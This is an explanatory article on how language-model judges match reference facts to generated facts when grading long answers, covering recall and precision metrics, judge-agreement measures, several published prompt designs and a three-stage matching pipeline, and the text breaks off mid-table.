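# Using a Language Model to Match Reference Facts to Generated Facts: How It Works and How Reliable It Is

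## What it means to match reference facts to generated facts

Fact matching is a step in the automatic grading of long answers, mostly answers written by large language models (programs that generate text). The evaluator starts with a list of facts that a complete answer should contain and marks the ones the answer conveys. The share of facts marked is a score for completeness. In the early evaluations of this kind, in 2003, human assessors did the matching. Today a second language model, called the judge, often does it. The judge is commonly given a holistic prompt, which is one long prompt that contains the question, the expected facts and the answer's facts, and asks for all the matches at once.

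Completeness needs its own score because an answer can contain no false statements and still leave out something important, such as a drug's one dangerous side effect. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) treats omissions of key information as a problem on par with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, and notes that early evaluation methods mostly neglected omissions.

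### An example with four facts

*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates the task with the question "Which European film directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970?" The reference answer has four entries, each a name with a sentence of evidence. The generated answer, which was made up to be hard to match, also has four entries.

| Reference fact | Nearest material in the generated answer | Relation |
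|---|---|---|
| Federico Fellini pioneered a blend of fantasy and autobiography and directed *8½* (1963) | "Il Maestro" directed *Eight and a Half* in the 1960s, a film known for merging imagination with personal experience | Paraphrase |
| Ryszard Boleslawski directed *Les Misérables* and shaped early European cinema with his visual storytelling | Richard Boleslavsky's work, especially a 1935 *Les Misérables*, influenced many | Partial match |
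| Ingmar Bergman was a master of existential cinema in the 1960s | Bergman Jr., Ingmar's son, belongs to a contemporary wave of stylists | Shared name, different person |
| Jean-Luc Godard revolutionized European cinema with *À bout de souffle* (1960) | Vincenzo Caputo, a contemporary director, draws on Godard's visual motifs | Omission |

Godard's name appears in the answer, but only as background to someone else. The answer contains nothing about what Godard did for European cinema, so the fact is missing.

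A reference fact is a statement that a complete answer should contain, and a generated fact is a statement extracted from the answer being evaluated. A match is a judgment that one or more generated facts convey a reference fact. A reference fact is covered if it has at least one match.

Generated text is usually judged to "convey" a reference fact if it entails that fact, meaning the text cannot be true unless the fact is also true. Entailment in the other direction is not enough. If the reference fact is "Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*", an answer containing only "Nolan is a filmmaker" does not match it, even though the reference fact entails that answer.

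Applied strictly, this test would reject even the Fellini row, because "Il Maestro" does not logically entail Fellini and "in the 1960s" does not entail 1963. Language-processing research therefore uses a looser definition, in which a text entails a statement if a typical reader would be justified in inferring it from the text. The Fellini match is acceptable under this definition, but the judgment depends on the reader's background knowledge, which is one reason two careful assessors can disagree.

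### Coverage recall and factual precision

Write F for the set of reference facts and G for the set of generated facts. Coverage recall is

R(G) = (1/|F|) × (number of facts in F that one fact or a set of facts in G covers)

where |F| is the number of reference facts. Ardestani and colleagues treat the Boleslawski row as a valid answer under another spelling, which gives 2/4 = 0.50. An evaluator who insists on the visual storytelling would count Fellini alone and report 0.25. Half credit for the partial match gives 1.5/4, or about 0.38. So the answer has no single score until somebody fixes a rule for partial support, and practice varies. The strict scores of Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, give partial support nothing. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, give it half a point, and they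 also penalize an answer that contradicts an expected fact. The formula above makes no such distinction: a contradicted fact and an absent one are both simply uncovered.

Factual precision, by contrast, is the share of generated facts that a trusted source supports, and it does not depend on the reference list. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke model-written biographies into short statements and checked each one against Wikipedia. On average, 58% of the statements in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. They note that the measure ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. In the film example, an answer cut down to one true sentence about Fellini would have perfect precision and a coverage recall of 0.25. The sentence about Caputo, if true, would help precision but not recall.

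The gap between precision and recall depends on the prompts. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured both for six fairly small or inexpensive models on three sets of prompts. On the LongForm prompts, GPT-4o-mini reached 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision, but on the LongFact prompts three of the six models had higher recall than precision, including GPT-4o-mini (42.6% recall and 38.6% precision).

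"Factual recall" can also mean a different quantity. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines one version as min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported facts in the answer and K is a target number. This measures whether the answer contains enough true facts, regardless of which ones. With K = 4, four true statements about four minor directors would score 1.0 while covering none of the reference facts in the table.

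Coverage recall has its own limitation, since it treats every reference fact as required and independent of the others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient. A good answer names several, but no particular dish is necessary, so two answers that name different dishes can be equally good. Coverage recall also doesn't detect when an answer includes every step in an object's history but puts them in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues address these problems by writing checks such as "mention at least two of the following", or a check on the sequence itself, so that the judge still makes a flat list of small decisions.

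### When several facts cover one

The formula allows "a set of facts" because an answer may spread the information in one reference fact across several sentences. Suppose one sentence credited Il Maestro with *Eight and a Half* and a later one described the film's mixture of imagination and personal experience. The two sentences would convey the Fellini fact only when taken together.

Any non-empty subset of the generated facts might cover a given reference fact, so the search is large. A set of n generated facts has 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets, which is 15 for four facts and 1,023 for ten. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined averaged 34.7 facts, and a set of 35 facts has more than 34 billion subsets to search for each reference fact.

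Nobody enumerates every subset of the generated facts. If only the score mattered, the evaluator could ask one question per reference fact, whether the answer as a whole entails it, because adding statements does not normally undo an entailment. Subsets matter when the evaluator also wants to know which generated facts entail the reference fact, since a verdict is hard to check without that information. Ardestani and colleagues found that three generated facts were enough in nearly all cases, but 35 facts still form 7,175 sets of one to three. A holistic prompt leaves this search to the judge, while the staged pipeline in *LongRecall* narrows the candidates before the judge compares anything.

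### Where the facts come from

Answers are written in prose, so they must be turned into lists of facts before matching, a step called fact extraction. A language model usually does this step too, and the way facts are extracted affects the score.

Extracted facts should be self-contained. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) counts a claim as self-contained if a reader can understand it without the surrounding text and it means the same thing alone as it did in context. "He directed it in 1963" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is or what "it" is. The usual fix is to replace pronouns and phrases like "the film" with the names they stand for.

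A name does not always identify who a fact is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", taken from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. If "She" is replaced with "Ann Jansson", the statement looks true because evidence about another Ann Jansson supports it. The fact needs the words "the Swedish footballer" to keep its meaning. The Bergman row has the same problem, because a reference fact that begins with only the surname could easily be matched to a fact about the son.

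Adding context makes a fact harder to support. If the rewritten fact also includes Jansson's birth date and club, a text must contain those details too. Gunjal and Durrett measured this effect with artificial evidence, written to support a claim's core but not some added detail. They found that 13.4% of all claims flipped from supported to unsupported with a loosely worded rewriting prompt, and 3.9% with a more restrictive one. When they checked the flipped claims by hand, they judged that 72.5% of the first group and 43.8% of the second contained more detail than they needed, so the real rates of flips due to unnecessary detail are lower.

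Matching also requires a choice of granularity, the size of the pieces. In an example from *Integrative Decoding* (2024), the sentence "Harry was born in London in 1980" contains two atomic facts, one for the place and one for the year. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a fact atomic. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition contentious and proposes, among other properties, that an atomic claim cannot be broken down further without losing meaning. In practice, granularity depends on the extraction method. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 with one method to 32.9 with another.

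For coverage recall, how the reference list is split into facts matters most, because it sets the denominator. In the film example, the answer covers 2 of 4 reference facts, and splitting one of them into three changes recall even if the answer stays the same. The Fellini fact can be split into the statements that Fellini directed *8½*, that the film blended fantasy and autobiography, and that it influenced European cinema. The answer conveys all three, so recall rises to 4 of 6. If the Godard fact is split into three instead, recall falls to 2 of 6, because the answer conveys none of its parts.

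| Reference list | Covered | Coverage recall |
|---|---|---|
| Four facts, none split | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Fellini fact split into three | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Godard fact split into three | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

The score halves between the last two rows even though the answer and the judge stay the same. Splitting a fact into three parts that are either all covered or all missed has the same effect as tripling its weight. Jafari and colleagues instead set weights explicitly by having a language model rate each reference fact for relevance and salience. Their weighted recall divides the summed importance of the covered facts by the summed importance of all reference facts. Splitting still affects this score because each of the three parts gets its own weight.

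The facts in the two lists should also be similarly detailed. Ardestani and colleagues split the generated answer to follow the structure of the reference, so that list entries are compared with list entries and sentences with sentences. If the reference facts are long and the generated ones tiny, nearly every match becomes a joint match. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, observes that an overly specific reference fact matches nothing, while an overly generic one matches every good system and so cannot distinguish between them. Dietz's annotation tool previews the matches while a person is still wording the fact.

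### From human assessors to word overlap

The method predates language-model judges and comes from TREC, a series of evaluations of search and question answering run by the US standards institute NIST. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot with 25 questions, such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", and eight sets of system responses. An assessor read the responses and listed "information nuggets", facts that could be judged either present in a response or absent. The assessor marked the nuggets that a good definition must include as vital, then noted where each nugget appeared in each response. The Reeve list had six nuggets, three of them vital (actor, accident, treatment). One sample response contained two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3.

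Assessors could not measure precision because it requires counting every fact in a response, and they found that unworkable. It is unclear, for example, how many facts there are in a fragment about Reeve starring on Sunday in ABC's remake of *Rear Window*. Voorhees used length instead, allowing each response 100 characters per nugget found before a penalty applied. A language model can now produce a count on request, but the spread from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography suggests that the difficulty remains and is only harder to see.

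The TREC 2003 question answering track used the nugget method and was, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2003), the first in which definition questions drew significant participation. Assessors matched nuggets to answers by concept, ignoring differences in vocabulary and syntax. In *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) tried to replace this laborious work with word counting. Their measure, POURPRE, finds the answer string that shares the most words with a nugget and uses the fraction of the nugget's words it shares as the match score. A nugget "A B C D" scores 3/4 against a string "B C D". They say the main drawback is that every word counts the same, so "year" earns as much as "Huygens" in a nugget about a space probe. They also tested variants that corrected for this by giving rare words more weight, but the best plain count outperformed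 all of them.

POURPRE ranked whole systems well, partly because the systems of that time mostly copied passages from documents, so correct answers tended to reuse the expected words. This is less true of models that write their own sentences. In the film example, leaving out function words, the correct Fellini pair shares two exact words ("film" and "cinema"), while the false Bergman pair shares four ("Ingmar", "Bergman", "European" and "cinema"). Word overlap therefore gives the wrong match a higher score. It also doesn't capture who did what to whom, or whether a name is the subject of a sentence or only background, as Godard's is.

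A language model can recognize that two statements match even when they share no words, which is why evaluators began using models instead of human assessors to match facts. According to Dietz, manual matching had been expensive enough to hold back the whole evaluation method. By 2024, TREC was comparing automatic nugget assignments with those made by its own assessors.

### Measuring the judge

Coverage recall grades the answer. A separate set of measures grades the judge, and one of them is unluckily also called recall.

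These are often computed over fact pairs, each made up of one reference fact and one generated fact. The film example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, two of which are true matches under the lenient reading of Boleslawski. A judge might accept the Fellini pair, wrongly accept Bergman Jr. for Bergman, and miss Boleslawski because of the spelling. Judge precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true matches, here 1/2. Judge recall is the share of true matches that the judge accepts, also 1/2. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.50. The coverage recall computed from this judge's matches is still 2/4, the correct score, because the false match offsets the missed one, so a correct score does not prove that the matching was correct.

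Ardestani and colleagues tested a matcher that accepts a reference fact only if its name occurs word for word in the answer. They treated labels from a separate language model as the truth. On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists of entities, the matcher had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.78. Its F1 fell to 0.27 on a subset chosen for disagreement between methods. For ExpertQA, where the answers are free-form paragraphs, they used a matcher based on shared strings of text, and its F1 was 0.01.

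Ordinary accuracy, the share of all pairs judged correctly, overstates how good a judge is when matches are rare. The imagined judge gets 14 of 16 pairs right, or 0.875, but a judge that rejected every pair would get the same score. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on true matches with the accuracy on true non-matches. For the imagined judge this is (1/2 + 13/14)/2, or about 0.71. For the judge that rejects every pair it is 0.50, the same as guessing.

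Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The imagined judge and the human labels agree on 0.875 of the pairs, but because there are so few matches, chance alone would produce about 0.78, so kappa is only 0.43. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

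Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. An evaluator scores many systems twice, once with human matches and once with the judge's, and compares the order of the systems under each set of scores. Without ties, tau is the number of system pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 expected from random order. If two rankings of four systems differ only by a swap of two neighbors, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Lin and Demner-Fushman report that researchers usually consider values above 0.8 good and aim for 0.9. Tau depends only on the order of the systems, so a judge that gave every system 20 points more than the human matches did would still have a perfect tau. Tau can also be high when many individual verdicts are wrong, provided the errors affect all the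 systems about equally.

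## What a matching prompt contains and what it returns

A matching prompt is a template that a program fills in with the material for one answer. The program then sends the prompt to the judge and extracts the verdicts from the reply. Most templates contain the question, the reference facts, the answer, a rule for what counts as a match, a list of permitted verdicts and a reply format. Each part fixes some decisions in advance and leaves others to the judge.

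As a baseline for *LongRecall*, Ardestani and colleagues wrote a holistic prompt in which the judge assigns zero or more generated facts to each reference fact. For the 2024 TREC evaluation, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, a whole answer and up to ten nuggets, and asked for one label per nugget.

Two more designs come from related tasks. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) scored summaries of news articles by having a judge look for each "key fact" in the summary's numbered sentences. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) studied whether models slant true information when they write for an institution with a goal, such as enrolling families in an insurance plan. Its judge instead takes each sentence and identifies the facts it expresses.

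| Design | Form of the answer | What the judge returns | Label for partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardestani and colleagues, baseline | Extracted facts | The matching generated facts for each reference fact | No |
| Pradeep and colleagues | Running text | A label for each nugget | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Numbered sentences | Yes or No for each key fact, with sentence numbers | No |
| Giannouris and colleagues | Numbered sentences and bullet items | The identifiers of the facts in each sentence | No |

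### The question, the reference facts and the answer

When reference facts are short, the prompt needs to include the question they answer. The nuggets "actor" and "accident" mean little without the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The *FineSurE* and *JANUS* prompts leave out the question, which works because their facts are full sentences.

Including the question in the prompt makes it unclear whether a match must also fit the question's terms. The film-director question, for example, covers 1930 to 1970. If an answer said that Godard's first film changed how Europeans made films in the 1990s, a judge could accept this as Godard's influence on European cinema or reject it as outside the period. The TREC prompt's instruction to work from both the query and the passage doesn't settle this.

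The number of reference facts per call varies. *JANUS* always uses six. The TREC lists have up to 20 nuggets, so a long list takes two calls, each with the full answer. The *LongRecall* baseline puts all the reference facts and all the generated facts in one prompt. Ten reference facts and 35 generated facts make 350 possible pairs, and the judge lists only the ones it accepts. If a pair is missing from the reply, the judge may have rejected it or never considered it. The TREC prompt reduces this uncertainty by requiring a label for every nugget, including the unsupported ones.

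The answer can go into the prompt as running text, numbered sentences or extracted facts. Running text needs no extraction step and keeps pronouns near the names they refer to. But a label on running text doesn't show which part of the answer it is based on, so anyone who doubts the label has to reread an answer of up to 400 words. Numbering the sentences lets the judge cite one without changing the answer's wording. Extracted facts let the judge cite something more specific than a sentence, but the prompt then contains only what the extraction step kept.

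### The matching rule

Under the TREC rule, the passage must "capture" the nugget. Under the *FineSurE* rule, a reader must be able to infer the key fact from the summary. Neither prompt defines "capture" or "infer", so in the film example the judge must decide whether the imagined reader knows that "Il Maestro" is Fellini.

The *JANUS* rule is much more detailed. A sentence matches a fact if it explicitly states the fact or clearly paraphrases it. Generic claims do not count. Recommendations and conclusions count only if they repeat concrete content, such as a number, a timeframe or a named limitation. A sentence that names a specific fee or requirement may match even without the exact number.

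Detailed rules can still leave hard cases. In the insurance scenario, one fact is that the annual out-of-pocket maximum is $8,900. One model's summary gave this figure in a bullet point, then closed with a remark about the plan's "high out-of-pocket limit". The judge could reject the closing remark because it is a conclusion without a number, or accept it because it names a specific limit. The prompt uses the word "may" on this point, so the judge has to choose.

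### The permitted verdicts

If a prompt allows only Yes or No, the judge has to count a partial match as either a full match or no match. The TREC prompt has three labels: "support" if the answer fully captures the nugget, "partial support" if it partially captures it, and "no support" if it doesn't capture it at all. The prompt gives no threshold for "partially", and GPT-4o used "partial support" more often than the human assessors did.

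Pradeep and colleagues illustrate the labels with an answer to a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. GPT-4o gave five sample nuggets these labels:

| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Support |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No support |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial support |
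| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the scale of the trade | Vital | Support |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partial support |

For these five nuggets, the strict score is 2/5, or 0.40, and half credit for partial support would raise it to 0.60. The labels do not record what was missing. Partial support for the firearms nugget could mean that the answer describes a sale but no firearms, or that it mentions firearms in another context. Anyone who wanted to apply a different rule for what counts as partial support would have to judge the nugget again.

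The TREC, *FineSurE* and *JANUS* prompts also have no verdict for contradiction.

### The format of the reply

The TREC reply is a list of labels in the same order as the nuggets, and the prompt forbids any explanation. This keeps replies short, but position is the only link between a label and its nugget. If GPT-4o returned nine labels for ten nuggets, a program could detect the error from the count but couldn't tell which label was missing. If GPT-4o skipped one nugget and added an extra label at the end, the count would be right, but several nuggets would get labels meant for their neighbors.

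*FineSurE* has the judge answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For each key fact, the judge repeats the fact's wording, answers Yes or No, and lists the numbers of the relevant sentences. The repeated wording shows which fact each verdict belongs to, whatever the order, as long as the judge copies it faithfully. *JANUS* instead uses separate identifiers for facts and sentences. The judge must return one entry per sentence and copy the fact identifiers exactly, and a program can check both.

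Judges don't always follow the format. Song and colleagues tested ten models on the key-fact prompt and found that GPT-4-turbo followed the format 99.8% of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo 74.5% and Llama2-70B 53.7%. Typical failures were broken JSON, stray text such as Python code, and replies that covered only a few of the facts or sentences. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The accuracy figures leave out these failures, because Song and colleagues computed each model's agreement with humans only from replies that followed the format. Llama3-70B had a higher correlation with human completeness scores than GPT-4-turbo (0.755 against 0.688), but its figure is based on fewer replies because it followed the format only 92.0% of the time.

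### From facts to sentences: FineSurE

The *FineSurE* reply yields two scores. Completeness is the share of key facts with at least one matching sentence, which is the same as coverage recall. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact. If two of a summary's three sentences together convey three of the four key facts, its completeness is 75% and its conciseness is 67%.

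Song and colleagues tested the prompt on REALSumm, a 2020 data set with 2,500 summaries by 25 systems. People had written the key facts and marked which ones each summary contained. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the completeness scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.688 with the human scores. (A Pearson correlation of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap, reached 0.484. When GPT-4 also wrote the key facts, working from a reference summary, the correlation fell to 0.571. Agreement with the human scores was much closer when each system's scores were averaged over all its summaries. The resulting ranking of the 25 systems had a rank correlation with the human ranking of 0.949 when people wrote the key facts and 0.905 when GPT-4 did.

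For single key facts, the judge's labels agreed with the human labels at 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The three human annotators agreed with each other about as much, at 0.66, though neither figure shows very close agreement.

In one disagreement, over a news story about a killing, the key fact was that prosecutors say there is evidence. The summary mentioned DNA evidence and an autopsy but no prosecutors. The human annotation counted the fact as present, and the judge did not. Either verdict is defensible when the rule's only criterion is that the fact can be "inferred".

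The correlation for conciseness was lower, at 0.505. Completeness depends only on whether a key fact has any match, while conciseness depends on which sentences the judge lists. The lower correlation may mean that judges are worse at locating a fact than at detecting it, though the two scores also differ in other ways.

The sentence numbers are also ambiguous. If the judge returns sentences 1 and 3 for a key fact, each sentence may convey the fact by itself, or the fact may require both together. The *LongRecall* baseline has the same ambiguity when the judge assigns two generated facts to one reference fact. Coverage recall is the same in both cases, but anyone checking the match needs to know which case applies.

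### From sentences to facts: JANUS

Giannouris and colleagues start from each sentence and identify the facts it expresses, so that they can count the words a response devotes to favorable and unfavorable facts and determine which kind comes first. They also use these matches to measure coverage, since a response includes a fact if any of its sentences expresses it.

The judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, was checked on 100 sentence-like units drawn at random from the responses. With six facts per unit, this made 600 decisions.

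| | Judge: absent | Judge: present |
|---|---|---|
| Human: absent | 533 | 2 |
| Human: present | 11 | 54 |

The judge and the human labels agreed on 587 of the 600 decisions, or 97.8%, with a kappa of 0.881. Most of the decisions are easy rejections, so a judge that never found a match would have agreed on 89.2%. In the table, 54 of the judge's 56 matches were also matches in the human labels, a precision of 0.96. The judge found 54 of the 65 human-labeled matches, a recall of 0.83. The matches it missed were mainly compressed paraphrases, clauses that expressed two facts at once, and sentences that dropped a number but kept the requirement it belonged to. The prompt explicitly allows a match in that last case, but the judge did not always apply the rule.

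Missing one mention in six affects the measure of coverage less than the measure of emphasis, which adds up the text of every mention. Across all 3,840 responses, the judge found about 99% of the supplied facts. If each fact had appeared only once, a judge that missed a sixth of the mentions could have found at most about 83% of the facts. Most of the missed mentions must therefore have been repeats of facts that the judge found elsewhere in the same response. The measure of order uses only the first mention of each fact, so it is wrong only when the judge misses that one.

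This task was also easier than the film-director example because the models had the six facts available when they wrote, and the facts in each scenario were deliberately distinct. No scenario was designed to include a confusable pair like Bergman and his son. A sentence-first prompt also has trouble with joint matches. If two sentences each convey half of a fact, the judge has to either list the fact under a sentence that doesn't fully express it or leave it out.

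### Sorting statements in both directions: Ragas

Some tools score missing and extra facts together. Ragas, a software library for evaluating language-model applications, has a metric called *Answer Correctness* that sorts statements into three groups: those in both the answer and the reference, those only in the answer, and those only in the reference. According to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, this takes three model calls, two to split the texts into statements and one to classify them all. The classification call is a holistic prompt, but it returns groups instead of pairs.

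In the library's example, the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer puts his birth in Spain in 1879. The year goes into the shared group, Spain into the answer-only group and Germany into the reference-only group. F1 is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.50. The contradiction about the country counts against the answer twice, as an extra statement and as a missing one.

The final score is a weighted average of F1 and the semantic similarity between the two texts, so it doesn't measure fact matching alone. In the documentation, an answer that differs from its reference only in writing "Jan" for "January" scores 0.95.

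A related metric, Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, leaves out the similarity measure and can report precision, recall or F1. Its recall differs from coverage recall because it combines counts from two different lists. The formula is TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of answer claims present in the reference and FN is the number of reference claims missing from the answer. Suppose the reference contains one claim about Fellini and one about Godard, and the answer conveys the Fellini claim in three smaller claims and leaves out Godard. Then TP is 3 and FN is 1, so recall is 0.75, although the answer covers only one of the two reference facts. Users can set how finely the model splits the texts, and by this formula the setting can change recall even when the answer and the reference stay the same.

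### Weighting facts by importance

A language model can rate the importance of the reference facts in a separate prompt or while it judges the answer. Pradeep and colleagues use a separate prompt, in which GPT-4o receives the question and the nuggets, again at most ten per call. It labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. Their main score counts only the vital nuggets. In the slave-trade example, this removes the nugget about slavery within Africa and raises the strict score from 2/5 to 2/4. The importance prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the answer's omissions can't affect which nuggets are labeled vital.

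Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, put the weighting into the judging prompt instead. They wanted to stop judges from rejecting good answers over small omissions, such as a software release date when the user had asked about a feature. They class facts as critical if they directly address the question, supporting if they add useful context, and trivial if they are optional details. They prompt the judge to identify the critical and supporting facts in a reference answer, check whether the evaluated answer contains them, and tolerate missing trivial facts. The judge returns the number of missed facts of each kind, a match ratio, a final score and an explanation.

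A customized GPT-4o, working without the new prompt, first judged answers to 192 questions about the documentation of Databricks, a data-software company, and agreed with human judgments 85.9% of the time. Five other judges then evaluated the same answers with the new prompt and agreed with humans 88.5% to 95.8% of the time, an average gain of 6.4 percentage points. Individual gains ranged from 5 to 19 questions.

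These results don't show how much the weighting helped, because the model and the prompt changed together. A fair test would run each of the five judges with and without the weighting instructions. The published procedure also has no formula for the final score, so the judge decides how much a missed supporting fact lowers the score. The judge has the answer in its prompt while it sorts the facts, so it could classify a fact as trivial because the answer left it out. The TREC arrangement avoids that risk but requires an extra call.

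### A model prompt

The prompt below applies some of these ideas to the film-director example. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

```
Decide which reference facts the answer conveys.

Question: Which European film directors influenced
European cinema between 1930 and 1970?

Reference facts (what a complete answer contains)
R1. Federico Fellini pioneered a blend of fantasy and
    autobiography and directed 8½ (1963).
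R2. Ryszard Boleslawski directed Les Misérables and shaped
    early European cinema with his visual storytelling.
R3. Ingmar Bergman was a master of existential cinema
    in the 1960s.
R4. Jean-Luc Godard revolutionized European cinema with
    À bout de souffle (1960).

Answer facts

G1. The Italian "Il Maestro" directed Eight and a Half in the 1960s. It merged imagination with personal experience and shaped European cinema.
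G2. Richard Boleslavsky's work, especially his 1935 Les Misérables, influenced many.
G3. Vincenzo Caputo, a contemporary director, draws on Godard's visual motifs.
G4. Bergman Jr., Ingmar's son, belongs to a contemporary wave of stylists.

Under the rules in the matching prompt, the model gives each reference fact one of three verdicts. The verdict is "full" if the answer facts convey all of the reference fact, "partial" if they convey at least one thing it states about its subject but not all of it, and "none" if they convey nothing it states about its subject. The subject must be the same person, and a shared name or topic is not enough. The model accepts nicknames, other spellings, translated titles and less exact dates. For a full or partial verdict, it lists the smallest set of answer facts that together justify the verdict and copies the words that do so from each one. It must never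 copy from the reference facts, R1-R4.

Return only JSON, with one entry for each of R1-R4:
[{"reference": "R_", "verdict": "full, partial or none",
  "matches": [{"answer_fact": "G_", "quote": "..."}]}]
```

The judge should return "full" for R1 with G1, "partial" for R2 with G2, and "none" for R3 and R4. Without Rule 3, the difference between "in the 1960s" and 1963 would make the Fellini match partial. Rule 4 makes multiple matches unambiguous, because the judge lists two answer facts together only if the verdict needs both. The evaluator can decide later how much credit to give a partial match without running the judge again.

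A program can check that each reference fact appears once in the reply, that every match has a G identifier, and that each quotation occurs word for word in the answer fact it is attributed to. The last check catches many cases of self-mapping, the error of matching a reference fact to itself, because words copied from R4 would not normally appear in G3.

The judge can quote the text accurately and still reach a wrong verdict. If it matched R3 to G4 and quoted "Ingmar", the reply would pass every automatic check. Asking for quotations may also have a drawback. Song and colleagues tried prompts that required an exact quotation as evidence, but for judging completeness they recommend plain instructions without one.

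## False matches in a holistic prompt, and a three-stage alternative

When Ardestani and colleagues ran their holistic prompt with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, most of the matches it returned for list answers were false. On QAMPARI, 36% were true, and on RoMQA, another dataset whose answers are lists of names, 23% were. The researchers attribute the false matches to two kinds of error and propose a three-stage pipeline for checking facts. With the same model, the pipeline was far more accurate on both list datasets and somewhat more accurate on the paragraphs of ExpertQA.

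### Self-mapping and topical matches

The Godard fact in the film example has no counterpart in the generated answer. A judge could still match the fact to itself, an error called self-mapping. It would then report the fact as covered and cite the statement that Godard revolutionized European cinema with *À bout de souffle*, which appears only in the reference list. A holistic prompt contains both lists, and no text in it resembles a reference fact more closely than the fact itself.

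Self-mapping doesn't always change the score. If the judge matched the Fellini fact to itself, the fact would still correctly count as covered, but the cited evidence would be useless. Ardestani and colleagues saw this error mainly on QAMPARI and RoMQA, where each fact is a name followed by supporting text.

A topical match links a reference fact to a generated fact that is about the same subject but makes a different statement. For example, the reference fact might be "Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*" and the generated fact "*Tenet* was directed by Nolan", which names the same director but a different film. This error was more typical of ExpertQA, where several sentences in an answer can discuss the same legal or medical issue.

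Ardestani and colleagues blame both errors on overload, meaning too many similar statements in one long prompt, but they did not test this by varying the prompt's length. Their results support the explanation only weakly, because the holistic prompt did worse on ExpertQA, where reference answers average 6 claims, than on QAMPARI, where they average 13 entries. The ExpertQA claims are harder to compare, which may matter more than their number.

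### Extraction, two filters and two checks

The pipeline first extracts facts. It uses simple rules to split list answers at numbers, bullets, colons and parentheses. It splits prose into the same units as the reference, either sentences or clauses. A language model then makes each fact self-contained.

Each reference fact then goes through up to four steps:

1. A lexical filter selects the generated facts whose wording is closest to the reference fact.
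2. A language model checks whether these candidates entail the reference fact. If they do, the fact is covered and the search stops.
3. If they don't, a semantic filter selects generated facts with a similar meaning, leaving out pairs that the model has already rejected.
4. The model checks the new candidates. If it rejects them too, the reference fact is uncovered.

The lexical filter uses a form of Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The *Inception* fact has seven distinct words. "The 2010 film *Inception* was directed by Christopher Nolan" contains all seven and adds two, so its similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. The *Tenet* sentence shares only "directed" and "Nolan" with the fact, which gives 2/10, or 0.20. Ardestani and colleagues set the threshold between 0.30 and 0.40, depending on the dataset, so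 the *Tenet* sentence would fail. Their version also allows small spelling differences, such as Boleslawski and Boleslavsky. A second measure, the longest sequence of characters two texts share, breaks ties.

The semantic filter finds matching facts that share few words, for example when one uses "car" and the other "automobile". An embedding model turns each fact into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the filter uses cosine similarity to measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Its threshold is between 0.60 and 0.65. This filter lets through more wrong candidates, such as a fact about the Nobel Peace Prize paired with one about the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the entailment check has to reject them.

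The check takes one of two forms. If a filter finds a single strong candidate, the model receives that candidate and the reference fact and answers "Match" or "No Match". If there are several, the model gets a multiple-choice prompt and selects the best candidate, the smallest set of candidates that together entail the reference fact, or none. Every candidate comes from the generated answer, so self-mapping cannot occur, but topical matches are still possible because the model may accept a candidate that is merely related to the reference fact.

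If every check gave the right verdict, the film example would run as follows:

| Reference fact | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boleslawski | Boleslavsky accepted | Search already over | Covered |
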